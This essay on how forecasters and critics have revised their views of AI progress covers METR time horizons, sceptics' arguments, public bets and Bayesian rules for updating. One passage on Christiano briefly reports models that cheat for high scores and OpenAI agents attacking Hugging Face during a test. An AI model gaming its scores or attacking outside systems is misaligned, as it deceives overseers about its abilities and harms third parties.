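| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

This calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data, although the October figure is close to Naam's. It suggests that both sides may be right, because the length of task that agents complete half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete reliably hardly changed.

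Uneven capability would keep agents' overall success rate on short tasks low even if they got much better at long tasks of other kinds. Agents still fail at most tasks that involve writing code to run finished models, and some of those tasks are presumably short. The rate will stay low as long as researchers keep assigning such work.

The trend is also uncertain because researchers may change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI itself warns about this, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The figures understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

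### Doubts about speed but not direction

The philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. He argues against the view that AI will soon automate AI research, then quickly far exceed human abilities and transform the world within a few years. Williams accepts that people who hold this view are right about the direction of AI, but he doubts the speed and scale they predict. In his account, a responsible sceptic does not call current models "stochastic parrots", deny that they can do things they demonstrably do, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce.

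He doubts this view partly because it predicts the largest and fastest change in human history, and predictions like that are usually wrong. That justifies starting with a low probability, but not keeping it low if evidence of faster progress accumulates, and some has. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's November report on Anthropic also suggests that progress has sped up.

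A sceptic about speed can still question how general the acceleration is. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public gain to catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's progress looks steadier. On OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures across the industry, according to iXBT.

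Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but readers who haven't seen it can reasonably be less convinced than METR's staff.

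Williams grants that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is conclusive, so he thinks sceptics must allow for being wrong and governments should take that possibility seriously. Someone who puts the chance of a very fast transformation at 10% is a sceptic by the standards of this debate, but a 10% chance of something that large would still justify a lot of preparation.

### Has AI already reached human level?

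In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment claiming that AI already has human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California, San Diego, argued that general intelligence means having a wide enough range of abilities in enough depth. They said it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind that works like ours, and that no person meets those conditions either. They pointed to models' success in mathematics, science and conversation. In a 2025 version of Turing's test, for example, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Since we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, they thought it fair to judge machines the same way.

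Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that a statistical approximation of intelligent answers isn't general intelligence. Mitchell's point about exams also counts against the comment's argument from fairness. We can judge people by a small sample of their behaviour because we know roughly what other abilities usually go with it, but we don't know that about language models.

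Much of this dispute is about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues had a strong case if it means performing well on a wide range of tests, but the evidence at the time was against them if it means learning unfamiliar things as efficiently as people do, which is closer to Chollet's definition. A month after the comment appeared, the leading models failed almost completely at the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better, so anyone who treated that failure as the decisive objection now has to reconsider.

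### Telling a reasoned refusal from an evasion

Three questions help show whether someone who keeps a sceptical view after an impressive result is reasoning or making excuses. Did they state their standard before the result? If they adopted a new standard, does it predict failures that nobody has seen yet? And when one of their predictions failed, did they become any less confident?

Chollet's successive ARC benchmarks do well on the second question. He and his colleagues published each new, harder version while the best models were still failing it, so anyone could see whether the failures lasted. By contrast, someone who waits for a model to solve a problem and only then explains why the problem was easy has made no prediction that could have turned out wrong.

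Marcus does well on the first question. In 2022 he listed five things he didn't expect AI to do by 2029, including following the plot of a new film and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He used the film example again in 2026, so he hasn't quietly replaced it. Models have since come close to meeting his standard for proofs, and may have met it.

Marcus predicted in May that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the freelance projects in a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index. He deserves credit for making a forecast that a higher score would prove wrong. But it wasn't very risky, because the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025.

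He does worst on the third question. He calls Claude Code "a real advance", but treats the gains from its tools as "yet another vindication" of his long-standing case for combining neural networks with symbolic AI. That is partly fair, because he recommended such combinations years ago. But if he takes failures as confirming his doubts about language models and successes as confirming his faith in symbolic tools, hardly any result can count against him. Large gains by models working without tools should count against his view, and the planning results are one example.

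Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, is among those who expect rapid progress. He had written that there were fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025. In August of that year, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Because he gave the eight-hour figure after the fact, it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, but it was specific enough to count against the view he had taken seriously. He acknowledged that progress had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

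Greenblatt's next expectation turned out too low. According to thezvi, he thought AI would speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR estimated that the overall acceleration at Anthropic was about 2. These aren't quite the same quantity, but even if AI caused only half of Anthropic's acceleration, the factor would be about 1.5.

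## Who has changed their mind, and what moved them?

Greenblatt had a number to compare with the result, so he could admit that he had taken the possibility of very fast progress too seriously. Most people who change their minds about AI leave less to check. The most useful cases come from people who published their earlier view, named the evidence that changed it and explained which parts they still hold. They have revised their views in both directions, some more than once.

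### Hofstadter and Matthews

In 2022 Douglas Hofstadter used nonsense questions to show how little GPT-3 understood. In a podcast interview about a year later, he described the trauma of having his "core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had always thought machines could in principle rival people, but expected it to take so long that he didn't need to worry.

No single result moved him. He listed the defeats of human champions at chess and Go, then better translation, then programs that gave sensible answers to hard questions. One surprise was more theoretical. His books explain the mind through loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, but information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction only. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network. (There is a loop of a kind, because each token the model writes becomes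 part of its next input.)

Hofstadter's view of where AI was heading had changed far more than his view of its writing, which he still thought was poor. In an essay for The Atlantic that July, he gave a detailed criticism of GPT-4's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

In a 2015 article for Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews warned that speculation about dangerous AI was distracting effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Eleven years later, in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he wrote that he had plainly been wrong. He blames his assumption that established institutions would react if something so important were coming, and his habit of dismissing any argument that needed several leaps of imagination as frivolous. He still doesn't expect AI to make the economy grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses people who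 do.

### Two programmers

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away. He had just written a small system for training chatbots, mostly by hand, because he found coding agents little help. On 26 December he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He said he went from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December, after the models improved.

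These statements are compatible. Karpathy changed his mind about whether agents were useful for his own work, but he didn't withdraw the ten-year forecast in the December post. He still complained that agents made conceptual mistakes like those of a hasty junior programmer and needed watching. Some of the change may come from the work itself, since his October project was an unusual kind of code that agents handled badly.

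George Hotz, who develops the machine-learning software tinygrad and blogs as geohot, made a larger revision. When GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 were new, he thought progress with current methods was about to level off because mediocre training data would produce mediocre models. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), he calls that argument "dumb" in retrospect. The argument is weak because models now also train on problems with checkable answers, so the average quality of human text doesn't have to limit them.

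Three pieces of work changed his view. He gave several models the same programming assignment, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the only one to pass every hidden test, with code a third as long as the other models'. Google's Gemini Neon wrote better low-level code for graphics chips than he could. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, directing a group of other models, built a faster server than he thinks he could have built in any reasonable time. These are one man's tests, but he chose tasks he is very good at, so he was well placed to judge the results.

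Hotz has believed since he was 15 that machines would eventually surpass him. He still opposes a pause on AI development in practice, because he fears it would concentrate power.

### Moving both ways

In *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, the blogger Alexey Guzey writes that in 2017 he thought human-level AI was decades away. In late 2022 he got early access to GPT-4, cried, and became convinced that GPT-5 would be human-level. By August 2023 he could no longer imagine a sudden takeoff, partly because he had spent weeks failing to make ChatGPT follow simple instructions, such as not giving up on a task. In 2024 he described language models as little more than fluent databases.

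Guzey also recorded evidence he had ignored at the time. In 2022 he expected that a network trained to imitate chess players rated 1000, 1100 and 1200 could imitate one rated 1300. His collaborator Jacob Buckman expected it to fail, and it did. Guzey also kept putting off rewatching a critical video about GPT-3 that had once persuaded him, because he was afraid of finding out he was wrong.

His 2024 view may have been another overreaction. Much of it rested on trick questions, such as whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and on how rarely he used GPT-4 after he stopped programming. He had used it constantly while programming every day, so his needs had changed as well as his opinion of the model. To his credit, he lists reasons to distrust him, including that OpenAI had made him leave after some months there.

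The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts even more often, but in smaller, quantified steps. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median dates were somewhat later. A forecast with a long tail of late dates can peak in one year and still put more than half of its probability on later years.

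| When | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the earlier model | AI expected to speed up research less before that point |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Better model and more evidence |
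| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Lifland from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In this forecast, an automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher can take over all of AI research, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the second.

The press reported the first revision as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project has also conceded that it overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, before METR published its experiment on the subject. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the later dates as confirmation that AGI was never coming in 2027. That was premature, because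 the new dates are also forecasts. For the same reason, it would be premature to treat the November revision as proof that the original scenario was right.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) bases his April revision on both measurement and judgement. He cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady doubling every four months, that second change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. It may have been right, but it lowers the requirement for an automated coder and is not a measured gain in capability.

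### After METR's November reports

Several prominent people changed their forecasts because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI Futures forecasters jointly predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

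Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, also gave a much more urgent warning that month. In 2023 he had told Patel there was about a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030. He now sees about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). The two figures concern different milestones, but the later one is higher. His case rested partly on METR's report, but in his lectures he also pointed to AI's progress in mathematics, models that cheat for high scores, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

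Karthik Tadepalli moved the other way after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that its report is no evidence about whether automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. In one model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

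Tadepalli's most interesting argument is about how much AI speeds up each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even with a sevenfold gain, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts that the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep the newest models, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. He calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's alternative was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. But it does show how much an estimate can depend on how the question is asked.

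Tadepalli also found it suspicious that people's revisions were so one-sided. Part of the explanation may be that some people are more likely than others to write about changing their minds. Suppose a report makes 100 people more worried and 100 less worried, and 20 of the first group post about it but only four of the second. Readers will see five times as many posts from people who became more worried, although average opinion hasn't moved. People whose views stay the same have even less reason to write. People who publicly change their minds are therefore a poor sample of everyone who saw the evidence, though their stated reasons are still worth checking.

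Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed with the direction of the November revisions but complained that people should have made many of them months earlier. AI companies had already been saying that their research was speeding up. He pointed out that in September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its published assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He thought anyone who needed a major revision in November had made a mistake earlier.

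### Changes of mind one can foresee

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed in an essay on the risk of an AI catastrophe that people often become much more worried when an impressive new model comes out, even if they had expected it to be impressive. He described this as a mistake, because people who already know what they will learn should already be worried.

The rule behind his argument follows from the laws of probability. Today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs one might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely it is:

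belief today = sum of (chance of each possible result × belief after that result)

In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Someone who says 10% today because the danger doesn't feel real yet is being inconsistent. They would also make bets that they later expect to lose money on. If they think the risk would be only 20% with a capable model, they should be glad to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 after a catastrophe. Once the model arrives and they put the risk at 50%, they will value that ticket at $50.

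The rule allows someone to predict the direction of a change. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of rising to 50%, balanced by a 20% chance of a much larger fall to 10%. But the rule limits the size of a likely rise. If there is a chance *q* that a belief *p* will grow to *x* times its current value, then *p* must be at least *q* × *xp*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. Someone who puts a risk at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%.

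Carlsmith noticed that his published estimates didn't match how he expected to feel later. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that AI dangerous enough to cause one would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of less than 8% even after such AI had arrived. He expected to be far more frightened at that point than an 8% risk would justify, so he withdrew the 5% as too low. He doesn't recommend adopting every fear one expects to have, because someone with a phobia of flying can know they will panic on the plane without having any reason to think it will crash.

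Hotz wrote that knowing something will happen eventually is different from seeing it happen. This is close to Carlsmith's description, although Hotz had also been wrong about timing and so did learn something new. Repeated surprises in the same direction are a clearer warning. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how two new coding models exceeded its author's expectations, and how the next models exceeded the revised expectations too.

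The rule also helps to judge Mowshowitz's complaint. Suppose someone in October thought METR was 60% likely to confirm a large speed-up. They would put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 40% if METR confirmed it, and at 10% if METR found nothing. Their October estimate should already have been 28%. If it was 15%, most of their November revision was overdue. Mistrust of company claims is a good reason to value an outside check, but not to assume the check will come back negative.

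The complaint applies less to Kokotajlo. According to thezvi, he had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration as fast as what occurred, and someone who is genuinely surprised should revise their view substantially. A critic would have to show that 4% was too low on the evidence available at the time.

Swinging back and forth can also be a sign of overreaction. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proved that if someone starts at probability *p* and updates correctly, the squared changes should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. Starting from 20%, that is 0.16. Someone who goes from 20% to 60% and back, twice, has reached 0.64 without learning the answer. That could happen to a careful person once, but anyone who does it regularly is overreacting to the news.

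### What bets can settle

People who make a bet have to write down what would prove them wrong. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course, and it got a D. Caplan, who was proud of having won every public bet that had come due, then bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades," Caplan wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." He lost the bet years before its deadline. The result was hard for him to dismiss because he had written and graded the exam himself. GPT-4 was also unlikely to have seen the exam in training, since nearly all of its training data came from before he set it.

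Caplan kept some of his doubts. In 2017 he had paid the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2030. Paying in advance solves the problem that Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings if humanity were extinct. But the terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Some people would accept that rate for reasons unrelated to AI, so the terms are weak evidence of how likely either man thought extinction was.

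Scott Alexander's bet on image models shows how much the result can depend on the judging. In 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor that these models would soon master prompts that specify how several things are arranged, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth. He would win if a model got at least three of five prompts right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

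Within about three months Alexander announced that he had won the bet. The Google model he used wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and some of the pictures got details wrong. After readers objected, he withdrew the claim. In 2025 the image generator in ChatGPT got all five prompts right, and he won. Alexander had been right that image models would improve, but at first he judged the evidence for his own side too generously. The winning generator worked differently from the image models of 2022, so the result doesn't settle whether enlarging the older kind would have been enough.

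### Keeping score in public

Rodney Brooks, the robot builder who criticised symbolic AI, published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has graded them every New Year's Day since and intends to continue until 2050. Many readers found the dates pessimistic at the time. Brooks has largely kept his view that new technology takes much longer to spread than its promoters claim, and has concluded that his dates were, if anything, too optimistic.

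He also predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he judged that it had appeared in 2023, and admitted that a year earlier he had expected it to combine neural networks with symbolic AI rather than be language models. Readers can see that he was right about the date but wrong about the technology only because he wrote down both expectations. His predictions are mostly about how quickly machines come into everyday use, though, so a good score doesn't show that he can predict what a language model will be able to do.

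Dated predictions work best when the forecaster can't choose the questions afterwards. In December 2022, Guzey predicted he would use GPT-4 for at least half an hour a day, but by mid-2024 his median was zero minutes. Fixed tests such as Caplan's exam and Hotz's assignment have the same advantage, because the person can't make them harder after seeing the AI's answers. Like any benchmark, they work best while the questions stay private.

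### When opponents work together

Debate has a weaker record of changing views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The worried group were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, discussed them at length, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

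Neither side moved much towards the other. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. The groups were much closer on a broader question over a longer period, whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. The sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. Severe harm included great unhappiness and a large fall in population as well as extinction.

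The participants could have moved this little without being stubborn, because they already knew many of each other's arguments and sensible people don't change their minds each time they hear the same ones. But one side's estimate was more than 150 times the other's, so at least one of them must be far from right. The project clarified the disagreement more than it reduced it. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly the world can change, and few events before 2030 could settle that.

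In a November 2026 debate, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed less than Patel had expected (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. By Bayes' rule, Erdil's estimate would rise to 50% if he saw evidence that was four times as likely if such AI is coming before 2029 as if it isn't. His median date for full automation is still 2040, but he also made predictions that can be checked much sooner. He expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
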